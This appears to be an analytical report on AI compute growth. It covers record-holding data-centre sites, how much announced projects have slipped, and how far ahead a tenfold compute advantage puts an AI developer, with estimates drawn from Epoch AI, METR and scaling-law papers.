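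The method doesn't work on some buildings, such as Amazon's standard data centres, which can each hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also points out that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, which makes the work harder for others to repeat.

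### The largest single sites since 2024

The table lists the sites that have held the record for computing capacity and those that Epoch AI projects will take it by the end of 2028. The past entries come from Epoch AI's June 2026 list, with later corrections. Prometheus appeared twice in that list but is left out here because, on the revised figures, it never led.

| Date | Site | Users | H100-equivalents |
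|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion | Google | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | xAI | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | xAI | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Anthropic | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | OpenAI, Microsoft | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Anthropic | 470,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Anthropic | 690,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,110,000 |
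| Late November 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,475,000 |
| *Expected* February 2027 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,820,000 |
| *Expected* October 2027 | Goodnight | Google | 2,000,000 |
| *Expected* November 2027 | QTS Cedar Rapids | Meta (unconfirmed) | 2,250,000 |
| *Expected* May 2028 | Fairwater Wisconsin | OpenAI, Microsoft (both likely) | 4,530,000 |

The later rows are less certain. The dates given for Goodnight and Cedar Rapids are from June, and the Colossus 2 projection is from August. A Stargate site in New Mexico, due at the end of 2028, could match Fairwater Wisconsin. In April, Epoch AI estimated the New Mexico site's final size at 4.6 million H100-equivalents.

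No site in the table stays the largest for long without expanding, and the lead has passed between companies repeatedly. A developer that announces the world's largest cluster two years ahead is also predicting how much its rivals will have built by then.

The projections also imply a slowdown. From June 2026 to May 2028 the record would grow about fourfold, or 2.1-fold a year, compared with 3.3-fold a year since August 2024. In June, Epoch AI expected growth to return to the faster trend around the start of 2028 because of Cedar Rapids and Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana. It has since cut its Cedar Rapids projection from 3.67 million to 2.25 million H100-equivalents, according to its *AI data centers updates*, and delayed its projected date for Hyperion by a year. An unannounced expansion could still make up the shortfall, but the builder would have to move very fast.

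### How announced sites have turned out

OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate in January 2025. The heise online article *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* relayed an early report that the joint venture had signed no contracts and that OpenAI and Oracle were building without SoftBank. By April 2026, however, all seven American sites showed activity, with a combined planned capacity of more than 9 gigawatts by 2029.

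Abilene was the only one of the seven with working chips at that point, and builders had started clearing its land more than seven months before the Stargate announcement. The plan was for the site to have 1.2 gigawatts of total power in 2026. Oracle said on 10 September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings. Epoch AI counts the last two as running since 1 November, which would mean the original site was finished on time. That date is only an extrapolation from how long an earlier building took, and Oracle hasn't given a date for those two buildings.

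OpenAI had also planned to enlarge Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts, but dropped the plan and said it would put the capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then took the neighbouring 900-megawatt site with the same builder, Crusoe. The extra chips will probably still arrive in Abilene, but for a different customer. When a developer cancels an expansion, its rivals may therefore get the capacity.

Other parts of Stargate are running late. OpenAI said its sites in Milam County, Texas, and Lordstown, Ohio, could reach a combined 1.5 gigawatts by 2027. Epoch AI expects Milam to be complete only at the end of 2028. In February 2026 it could see no large data centre under construction at Lordstown, and the authorities there have since banned future data centres. OpenAI has also paused its Stargate project in Britain. *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, by Cleanview, compares the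 programme unfavourably with its competitors, even though the first two Abilene buildings went from vertical construction to operation in 12 months, faster than any other project Cleanview had measured.

At Epoch AI's usual rate of about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, the seven sites' 9 gigawatts would cost $270 billion. Even with the added cost of private power plants, the sites probably account for little more than half of the $500 billion.

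Microsoft's claims about Fairwater Wisconsin were accurate for the first building but much less informative about the rest. According to heise online's *Microsoft unveils the "world's most powerful data center"*, the company planned to have hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's Blackwell chips running there in early 2026. Microsoft announced the start of operations on 16 April, and Epoch AI estimates the first building's capacity at 446,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 180,000 chips.

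Microsoft also said the finished site would have ten times the computing power of the best-equipped data centre of the time. The largest site then had about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and Fairwater should pass ten times that number, or 3 million, in May 2028. The comparison will be out of date by then, because Colossus 2, today's largest site, already has nearly 1.5 million. The finished Fairwater would be about three times as large as Colossus 2 is now. Microsoft paused construction of the second phase in January 2025 and later replaced the original layout with a new design for nine buildings.

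Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of delayed and cancelled AI data centres. Epoch AI's dataset covers 99 sites, with an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, but it includes planned sites only once construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely. It omits projects that fail before then, so it makes the industry look more reliable at completing projects than it is.

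Epoch AI's revisions allow a small test. The table covers five of the largest sites for which Epoch has published both an earlier and a later date for roughly the same milestone.

| Site | Milestone | Earlier date | Latest date | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million H100-equivalents | July 2026 | June 2026 | 2 weeks earlier |
| New Carlisle | 0.82 million | June 2026 | October 2026 | 4 months later |
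| Abilene | Last two buildings | July 2026 | November 2026 | 4 months later |
| Prometheus | 1 million | October 2026 | July 2027 | 9 months later |
| Hyperion | At least 2.8 million | January 2028 | December 2028 | 12 months later |

The median slip is four months, and the only early site belongs to SpaceXAI. Five sites are far too few for a reliable average, and some of the changes reflect better information rather than slower building. But Epoch AI revised the earlier dates after only months. Those dates were also an independent group's estimates, and companies' own dates may well be more optimistic. Sites with years of construction left have time to slip again.

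### Do larger clusters take longer to build?

Epoch AI argues that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of delivery time. A developer can rent up to $30 million worth of chips almost at once, while buying up to $1 billion worth takes about six months. Spending around $3 billion requires a new data centre, which takes one to two years. Spending $10 billion to $30 billion requires a very large data centre and probably a power plant, which takes two to three years. Spending $300 billion would require new chip factories, which take four or five years.

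The argument also assumes that investors don't know how much a thousandfold expansion would earn, so they pay for a tenfold one, wait to see what the resulting models bring in, and then decide on the next. As each expansion takes longer to build, investors wait longer to see that revenue, and growth slows.

Epoch AI illustrates this with OpenAI, which had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, or 2035 with longer delivery times. The five-year difference makes sense if the delays accumulate. Growing 2.2-fold is about a third of the way to tenfold on a logarithmic scale, so each 2.2-fold increase adds about four months to the delivery time. Over five increases, the extra waits of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 months add up to five years.

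That sum holds only if companies finish each step before starting the next, and in practice they overlap them. xAI bought the warehouse for Colossus 2 less than three weeks after the first site reached 200,000 chips, and four months before it released Grok 4. Stargate's partners are building at several sites at once. If a developer orders the next cluster without waiting for results, the extra delivery time delays it only once. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold steps, so the date would slip by a little under two years, to around 2032.

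The underlying claim about delivery times is better supported. xAI needed four months to get 100,000 H100-equivalents running at Colossus 1 and 15 months to reach 1.1 million at Colossus 2, or 11 months more for an elevenfold increase. But Abilene, which is slightly smaller than Colossus 2, took 29 months, so for clusters of this size the choice of builder can matter more than a tenfold difference in scale. Elsewhere in the same piece, Epoch AI instead estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds eight months, and says that four is plausible.

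Longer delivery times would slow growth in a developer's total compute before they slowed growth in its training compute. Epoch AI thought that developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years by devoting more of their chips to training, which would leave fewer for experiments.

### A forecast for Meta Hyperion

Meta's Hyperion site shows how these delays and deductions combine. Meta began clearing the land in December 2024. In July 2026 it said it would expand the site to 5 gigawatts (Compton, 2026, *Meta expands Louisiana data center in $50B AI push, boosting rural community*). The budget rose from $10 billion to $50 billion (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center*).

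Estimating when a cluster will arrive starts with discounting its announced size. If Meta's 5 gigawatts is total facility power, about 4.2 would be left for computing hardware. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects about a quarter of that, 1.1 gigawatts, at the end of 2028 and half, 2.1 gigawatts, a year later. The $50 billion budget also looks too small for the full cluster. At Epoch AI's rates, it would roughly cover the buildings and utility works for 4.2 gigawatts, but the servers would cost more than $100 billion on top.

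On 27 November 2026 nothing was running at Hyperion, although satellite images from September showed three finished buildings with their cooling nearly complete. The main obstacle seems to be electricity. The local utility, Entergy Louisiana, estimates that two gas plants next to the site will be working by the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that all nine buildings will be running by then, with 2.84 million H100-equivalents. As recently as September, Epoch AI had expected the site to be ready at the beginning of 2028.

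Some of Hyperion's capacity will go to inference. Meta doesn't publish the split, but OpenAI used about half of its capacity for inference in 2025. If Meta does the same, Hyperion in 2028 would have 1.42 million H100-equivalents left for research and training, which would use about an eighth of the power that Meta announced. That would still be more than all of Prometheus, which should have about 1 million by mid-2027, so Meta would have a good reason to move its largest training run to Hyperion.

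Three sets of assumptions give a range for the first major model trained mainly at Hyperion.

| | Early | Central | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough buildings due | January 2028 | December 2028 | December 2028 |
| Further delay | None | 4 months | 12 months |
| Share used for inference | None | Half | Half |
| H100-equivalents for R&D | 0.95 million | 1.42 million | 1.42 million |
| Working chips to release | 5 months | 8 months | 12 months |
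| Model released | June 2028 | December 2029 | December 2030 |

The early case assumes that Meta finds power for the three finished buildings a year before the gas plants are due, serves its customers from other sites, and works as fast as xAI did on Grok 4. The central case adds the median delay from the five sites above, and the late case assumes that Hyperion loses another full year, as it already has once. The eight-month estimate from chips to release is between xAI's pace and OpenAI's with GPT-4, and the twelve-month estimate allows for a longer round of experiments.

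The most likely date is therefore around the end of 2029, about three and a half years after Meta announced the 5-gigawatt plan. A 100-day run on 1.42 million H100-equivalents, at 35 per cent utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, would perform about 8.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 17 times the estimate for Grok 4. It would use 27 per cent of the site's R&D compute for the year, a larger share than any of the three companies Denain and Wu studied devoted to final runs. If the share were about a tenth, as at OpenAI, the run would be only six times as large as Grok 4's.

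Meta could release a smaller model from Hyperion sooner, or link the site to Prometheus and train across both. The best early evidence will be heat from the first three buildings. If drones or satellites detect it during 2027, a release in 2028 becomes much more likely.

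## How far ahead does ten times the compute put a developer?

In the central forecast, Meta's first major training run at Hyperion would use 17 times as much compute as Grok 4's, but the two models would be nearly four and a half years apart. Even if the largest training runs grew only 2.1-fold a year, the slow rate projected for the largest single site until 2028, they would by then use about 26 times as much compute as Grok 4's, which would put Meta's run behind the trend.

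A tenfold expansion needs the same correction. With Epoch AI's seven-month doubling time for the largest single site, the formula is:

change in relative compute = expansion factor ÷ 2^(months taken ÷ 7)

A developer that takes two years to expand its compute tenfold ends up at 0.93 times its starting position relative to the record, because the record grows 10.8-fold in that time. If the developer finishes in one year, the record grows only 3.3-fold and the developer's relative position triples. If the project slips to three years, its relative position falls to 0.28 times where it started. Every seven months of delay halves the developer's final position relative to the record.

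A tenfold expansion over two years could raise a developer's compute relative to the record to 1.9 times its earlier level if the record grows 2.3-fold a year, or cut it to 0.38 times that level if the record grows 5.1-fold a year. The record's growth rate could be anywhere in that range.

xAI did slightly better than the trend. Its largest site grew elevenfold between September 2024 and mid-June 2026, while the trend implies 8.4-fold growth. Colossus 2 was then about 1.6 times the size of New Carlisle, the previous record-holder. A rival's total capacity can be a tougher standard than the single-site record, though. OpenAI's grew seventeenfold in the two years to the end of 2025, so a developer that grew tenfold over those years lost about 40 per cent of its position relative to OpenAI.

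### From a multiple to months

Suppose a developer really does have ten times as much training compute as its rival. Its capability lead is the number of months the rival needs to reach the level that the developer has reached now. If the rival grows at a steady rate, the calculation is:

lead in months = 12 × log(advantage) ÷ log(rival's growth factor per year)

The lead is the time a rival needs to increase its training compute tenfold. If that compute grows 4.5-fold a year and the rival's algorithms stay the same, the lead is 12 ÷ log₁₀(4.5), or about 18 months. But the rival's algorithms will improve too. If they add a further threefold a year, its effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, and the lead shrinks to 12 ÷ log₁₀(13.5), or about 11 months.

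The threefold rate for algorithms is a rough estimate. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses 2.8-fold, based on earlier research on language models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates 3.5-fold, but with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about twofold to 37-fold. A tenfold compute advantage would give a lead of 13 months at the low end of that interval and 5 months at the high end.

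The rival's compute may also grow at a different rate. The table shows how long a tenfold advantage would last at several rates.

| Rival's growth in training compute per year | Basis for the rate | Lead if methods stand still | Lead if methods improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | Recent growth of the largest training runs | 17 months | 10 months |
| 4.5-fold | Middle of a 2024 estimate of 4- to 5-fold | 18 months | 11 months |
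| 3.3-fold | Largest single site since August 2024 | 23 months | 12 months |
| 2.5-fold | World sales of AI computing capacity | 30 months | 14 months |
| 2.1-fold | Largest single site, projected to May 2028 | 37 months | 15 months |
| None | Rival cannot get more chips | No limit | 25 months |

When algorithmic progress is included, ten times the compute puts a developer 10 to 15 months ahead of any rival that keeps building training clusters. A chip shortage would make an existing lead last longer, because the rival would have to catch up mainly through better methods.

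Smaller compute advantages give a much shorter lead. At 13.5-fold annual growth, the threefold advantage from a one-year expansion equals about five months. The 1.6-fold advantage of Colossus 2 over New Carlisle would equal a little over two months, but only if SpaceXAI and Anthropic had each used their whole site for one training run.

### Faster research

Extra compute also lets a developer run more experiments and find better methods sooner. In a simple model, research speed is proportional to compute raised to some exponent. With an exponent of one half, ten times the compute gives √10, or about 3.2, times the speed.

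The evidence for an exponent of one half is thin. In their main model, Whitfill and colleagues treat experimental compute as the only input to research, which implies an exponent of 1 if doubling the experiments doubles the progress. In an appendix, they add human researchers and use an earlier estimate for OpenAI that gives labour a weight of 0.67, leaving 0.33 for compute. One half is a compromise between the two. A better estimate is hard to get from OpenAI's data alone because its staff and compute grew at the same time.

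The choice of exponent matters a lot. Ten times the compute gives 2.1 times the research speed with an exponent of 0.33, and ten times the speed with an exponent of 1. Even at 3.2 times the speed, a developer whose methods would normally improve threefold in a year would improve them 32-fold. The extra improvement from that one year would be worth about as much as the original tenfold advantage in chips. This faster progress doesn't last, because good ideas get harder to find.

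### Whitfill's model of compute and progress

Whitfill and colleagues built their model to ask how a slowdown in compute would affect AI progress. They measure progress by time horizon, a metric developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. The first equation links it to effective compute:

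time horizon = F(A × C)

C is training compute, A is the gain from better algorithms, and F is an unknown function. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments. A larger λ means extra experiments help more, and a larger β means the difficulty of finding ideas increases faster as A rises. If E keeps growing at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. Whitfill and colleagues say it settles within only months at the present pace of expansion.

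They then add two facts. From 2019 to 2025 time horizons doubled about every seven months, and compute also grew at a roughly constant rate. If training and experiments keep constant shares of R&D compute, both facts can hold only if F is a power law, meaning that a given percentage increase in effective compute always gives the same percentage increase in time horizon. It follows that:

growth rate of time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of R&D compute

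Here ε measures how strongly time horizon responds to training compute with the algorithms held fixed. If compute growth halves, so does the growth of time horizons. Adding human researchers makes that cut about 45 per cent rather than half.

To test whether ε is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each developer used nearly the same methods for every model in its family, so differences in ability should come mostly from compute. The researchers ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred other time horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation in 30 data points, or 95 per cent after an adjustment for models that were too small or too large for their training data. They estimate ε at 0.454, so ten times the training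 compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long (10^0.454).

The fit flattens slightly at the top, which could mean that returns fall as models grow, but two families are too few to tell.

Whitfill and colleagues designed the model to describe growth over time, but it can also be used to compare two competitors in the long run. If one developer permanently has ten times its rival's experimental compute and keeps its discoveries to itself, its algorithms end up better than the rival's by a fixed factor. The results below use the appendix's estimate of 0.95 for λ/β.

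| Exponent on compute | Initial research speed | Long-run advantage in algorithms | Extra lead | Total lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 2.1 times | 2.1 times | 3 months | 14 months |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 3.0 times | 5 months | 16 months |
| 1 | 10 times | 8.9 times | 10 months | 21 months |

The total includes the 11 months from the larger training run. The months beyond those 11 disappear if the rival learns the methods from publications, from staff who change jobs or from training on the leader's outputs.

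### Forecasts and the 2026 measurements

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecasts on OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending to 2030. In these projections, spending follows the historical trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. With that slowdown, models that complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If returns also flatten, even the milestone for week-long tasks is delayed by seven years instead of two.

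Progress has already been faster than the 2019–2025 trend. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) noted that the trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours (confidence interval 5.3 to 66). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. If that doubling rate continued, they would reach a working month, about 167 hours, around September 2027, before the projected slowdown in compute begins.

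The growth rate of time horizons has nearly doubled, so under the model the growth rate of compute should have nearly doubled too. But OpenAI's capacity grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, only a little faster than the 3.3-fold a year that a seven-month doubling time implies.

Two explanations could account for the difference, and they imply different leads. If ε is still 0.454, effective compute must be growing about 160-fold a year, mostly through better methods. A rival would then need one and a half doublings of its time horizon, or about five months, to make up for a tenfold disadvantage in training compute. Alternatively, ε may have roughly doubled because newer training methods turn compute into long-task ability more efficiently. In that case, ten times the compute gives a time horizon nearly eight times as long, and the lead is still about 11 months. Some increase in ε is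 plausible because the Llama and Qwen models in the test predate most of the recent reinforcement learning. A lead between five and 11 months fits the evidence best.

The shorter end may apply mainly to software. Epoch AI found that AI capabilities had accelerated on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. Progress on messier work may be slower, in which case a rival would need longer to close a given gap. According to Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, extrapolated METR-style time horizons at 80 per cent reliability are 33 times those OpenAI found in its own internal work, and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than such extrapolations predict.

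### Do the returns to a larger cluster diminish?

Gundlach and colleagues argue that developers with vastly more compute will eventually have little advantage over those with small, fixed budgets. They start from a scaling law for loss, the standard measure of a language model's error in predicting text:

loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7, and each tenfold increase in compute removes 30 per cent of the loss above that level. A rival with ten times the compute of a small 10²⁰ FLOP run would have a loss 0.26 lower. At around the size of Grok 4's run, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the loss is only 0.03 lower than for a run a tenth as large, which is about an eighth of the gap for the small run.

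In the main scenario, one developer spends $1,000 on every model it trains while another increases its spending 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better algorithms. The richer developer's lead grows for about three years and then shrinks, because it has already removed most of the error that the poorer developer is still removing. With the smaller exponent from an older scaling law, the lead peaks after nine or ten years.

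This argument is consistent with the calculated 11-month lead. A rival with a tenth of the compute still needs 11 months to reach the leader's current loss, however large the two models are. If loss is the right measure of a lead's value, diminishing returns make those 11 months less valuable.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that whether a richer developer's lead lasts depends on the metric. Three of its five authors also worked on *Meek Models*. If a metric has a ceiling, as a test score does, the gap between a rich developer and a poor one eventually closes. If it has no ceiling, the gap closes only if the metric grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself grows extremely slowly. Time horizon grows much faster than that, so a lead on that metric persists.

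One statistical model can produce both results. Fogelson and colleagues treat a long task as a series of steps that must all succeed, with the same small chance of error at each. An AI model's chance of success is then 0.5 raised to the power of task length divided by time horizon. If a leader has a 27-hour horizon and a rival has a tenth of its training compute, an ε of 0.454 gives the rival a horizon of about 9.5 hours. On one-hour tasks, the leader succeeds 97 per cent of the time and the rival 93 per cent. On 27-hour tasks, the figures are 50 and 14 per cent.

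If both time horizons grow tenfold, both models complete more than 99 per cent of one-hour tasks, so a customer with short tasks has little reason to pay for the better one. On 270-hour tasks, the better model again completes 50 per cent and the other 14 per cent. The value of a compute advantage therefore depends on whether customers keep finding longer tasks to assign. The best chess engines are still improving, but most users don't need a stronger one because a cheap phone can already beat the world champion.

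Gundlach and colleagues found mixed evidence of convergence in practice. Among models that cost customers $0.50 to $1 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to run, the best came very close to the best models at any price. When they grouped models by size instead, the gap seemed constant or growing. They also doubt that their argument covers reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which frontier developers now rely on and which let models learn things that aren't in human text.

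### Compute or better methods?

A rival with a smaller cluster might compensate with better methods. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effects of compute and methods. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a regression to split the differences in score into four parts: training compute, progress shared by the whole field, the developer's own methods, and factors specific to the individual model.

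Compute accounted for 77 per cent of the performance of the best early model, Llama 2 70B, and 88 per cent for the best late one, GPT-4.5, which used nearly 5,000 times as much training compute. Shared progress was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute, or roughly 3.4-fold a year, close to the threefold rate used above. The timing of that progress is less clear, because the regression attributes all of it to the first half of the period.

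The result for GPT-4.5 relies on an outsider's guess at its training compute, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That guess is probably too high, since it is eight times the public estimate for Grok 4, a later model. If the real number were ten times lower, compute would still explain most of the improvement since Llama 2, though a smaller share than the guess implies. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models whose compute estimates came from that source, and compute remained the largest factor at the frontier.

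They also left out reasoning models, which use extra compute to work through a problem before answering. When they added the ten in their data, frontier progress appeared less dependent on training compute, though compute still mattered most. Nearly all leading models now reason this way, so the 88 per cent figure may overstate the role of training compute today.

Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32 per cent of the variation in scores. The developer's methods explained 14 per cent, and nearly half was specific to the individual model. The frontier figure is much higher because it compares two models with vastly different amounts of compute. Competing developers have much more similar amounts of compute at any one time, so differences in method can matter more between them.

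A tenfold advantage in compute would easily outweigh the estimated differences in efficiency between OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In the main regression, the highest of their estimates is only 2.2 times the lowest, and the margins of error are too wide to rank them. Individual models vary far more. Among the major developers, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, even after allowing for developer and release date.

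That 41-fold spread gives a rough idea of how often the developer with more compute would have the better model. If efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and two equally skilled developers each release one model, a developer with ten times the other's compute has the better model about 87 per cent of the time. With three times the compute, the figure is about 70 per cent. The true odds are probably higher, because the spread includes small and specialised models, and developers take more care with their largest runs.

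The regression also shows diminishing returns on a test with a ceiling. For the average model, ten times the compute would raise a score of 50 per cent to 69 per cent. GPT-4.5 scored 84.6 per cent, and the same increase in compute would take it to about 92 per cent. The estimated effect of compute is less than half as strong for the larger half of the major developers' models as for the smaller half. Using the estimate for the larger half, GPT-4.5 would gain only about five points. *Meek Models* predicts this pattern, which is compatible with compute being the main reason one frontier model beats another.

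### What if AI does the research?

All these estimates treat compute and research talent as separate things. If AI models do the research, a developer can turn chips into researchers.

AI has apparently begun to speed up AI development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on Anthropic's internal data. Its main finding, as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could speed up other developers, which suggests that it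 considers its methods a valuable part of its lead.

If research on algorithms speeds up equally for every developer, a lead in chips puts a developer fewer months ahead, although the gap in ability at any moment stays the same. Suppose this research goes twice as fast everywhere, so that methods improve ninefold a year instead of threefold. Effective compute then grows about 40-fold a year, and a rival makes up a tenfold disadvantage in seven and a half months instead of 11.

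Automation also makes research depend more on compute. In Whitfill's model with human researchers, compute has an exponent of 0.33 and labour 0.67. Once AI supplies the labour, the number of researchers depends on the number of chips, so compute's exponent becomes the sum of the two, which is 1. A developer with ten times the compute then does research ten times as fast, instead of 2.1 times. Its long-run advantage in algorithms rises from about twofold to ninefold.

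These two effects nearly cancel when the lead is measured in months. The leader's total advantage in effective compute grows from about 21-fold to 89-fold, but its rival catches up faster, so the lead stays at around 14 or 15 months. A lead of that length would represent much more progress than it does now.

A feedback loop could enlarge the lead further. If better algorithms also let each chip do proportionally more research, every 1 per cent improvement leads to another 0.64 per cent (0.67 × 0.95), then a further 0.4 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 2.8 per cent. Because each round is smaller than the last, progress doesn't keep accelerating without more chips, but the long-run advantage from ten times the compute rises from ninefold to about 400-fold. That figure is too uncertain to take literally, because it extends an estimate made from human researchers at one company to an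 unprecedented situation, and a small increase in either factor would make it far larger.

Automation would also undermine the other findings. Whitfill and colleagues explicitly exclude the case in which AI labour drives progress without more compute, so their projected delays would no longer apply. The distinction Mertens and colleagues draw between compute and methods would mean much less, because a developer could use its compute to produce the methods. Fogelson and colleagues still expect poorer developers to catch up eventually on any metric with a ceiling, as long as some progress keeps spreading across the field, but catching up could take much longer if the leaders keep most of their discoveries secret.

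The size of the lead depends heavily on whether research needs experiments that AI labour can't replace. If every new idea has to wait for a large test run, adding thousands of AI researchers will mostly lengthen the queue for chips, and the exponent on experimental compute will matter more than the supply of labour. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

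## Have the developers with the most compute had the best models?

If ten times the compute is worth about 11 months, the leading developers' models should be close together, because their compute differs by much less than tenfold. Of the five largest developers, OpenAI used the most compute in December 2025, less than three times as much as SpaceXAI, which used the least. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates in millions of H100-equivalents, covering research, training and inference.

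| Developer | December 2024 | December 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 4.5-fold |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 3.8-fold |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 5.7-fold |
| Meta | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 4.0-fold |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 3.0-fold |

xAI's plan for a tenfold expansion became public at the start of this period, yet its compute grew more slowly over the following year than that of the other four.

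### How reliable are the estimates?

The figures for OpenAI and SpaceXAI rest mainly on the companies' own statements. For OpenAI, Epoch AI spread the company's reported 1.9 gigawatts across the mix of chips Nvidia was selling (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). As a check, it converted OpenAI's $16.3 billion cloud bill for 2025 into chips at typical rental prices and got 1.64 million. For SpaceXAI, it added about 61,000 H100-equivalents at rented and smaller sites to the 554,000 at the two Colossus sites.

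Anthropic hasn't published its computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates it by multiplying 1.4 gigawatts, a figure OpenAI gave its own investors, by about 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt. The estimate is weak because it depends on a competitor's guess, and Anthropic's spending suggests a lower number. Anthropic's estimated power was 74 per cent of OpenAI's, but its cloud bill of $6.8 billion was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could each explain part of the difference.

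The compute of DeepMind and Meta's AI division is even harder to estimate, because they share chips with the rest of their parent companies. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that 69 per cent of them were running and that 46 per cent of those served DeepMind. For Meta, it similarly assigns about half the working chips to frontier AI and most of the rest to the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. These shares are based mainly on remarks by executives and analysts. DeepMind could easily have had more compute than OpenAI, and Meta could have ranked anywhere from second to fifth.

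### What has changed in 2026?

Anthropic has been catching up with OpenAI in compute spending. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. In testimony, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put the company's 2026 compute spending at $50 billion, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. On those figures, Anthropic now spends about 80 per cent as much as OpenAI.

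Its share of the chips may be smaller, since it pays SpaceX high prices for some of them. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts that each company will have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year, which would make them roughly equal.

SpaceXAI has more chips than in December but rents many of them out. Epoch AI estimated that SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents left for its own use in mid-2026, after subtracting only Colossus 1. If Anthropic was also renting 95,000 of the newer chips at Colossus 2, SpaceXAI had about 870,000 H100-equivalents left.

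### Who had the best models?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines an AI model's scores on many tests into a single number. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models.

The next table lists each developer's best model on two dates, judged by Epoch AI's scores. The observed lag is the time since a rival first matched that model's score. The expected lag is how long a developer would need to reach OpenAI's December 2025 compute if its effective compute grew 13.5-fold a year.

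| Developer | Expected lag (months) | Best model, end of 2025 | Observed lag (months) | Best model, end of August 2026 | Observed lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1) | 0 | GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7) | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | under 1 | Gemini 3 Pro (153.1) | 1 | Gemini 3.7 Flash (157.1) | 6 |
| Anthropic | 2 | Claude Opus 4.5 (150.0) | 5 | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | 0 |
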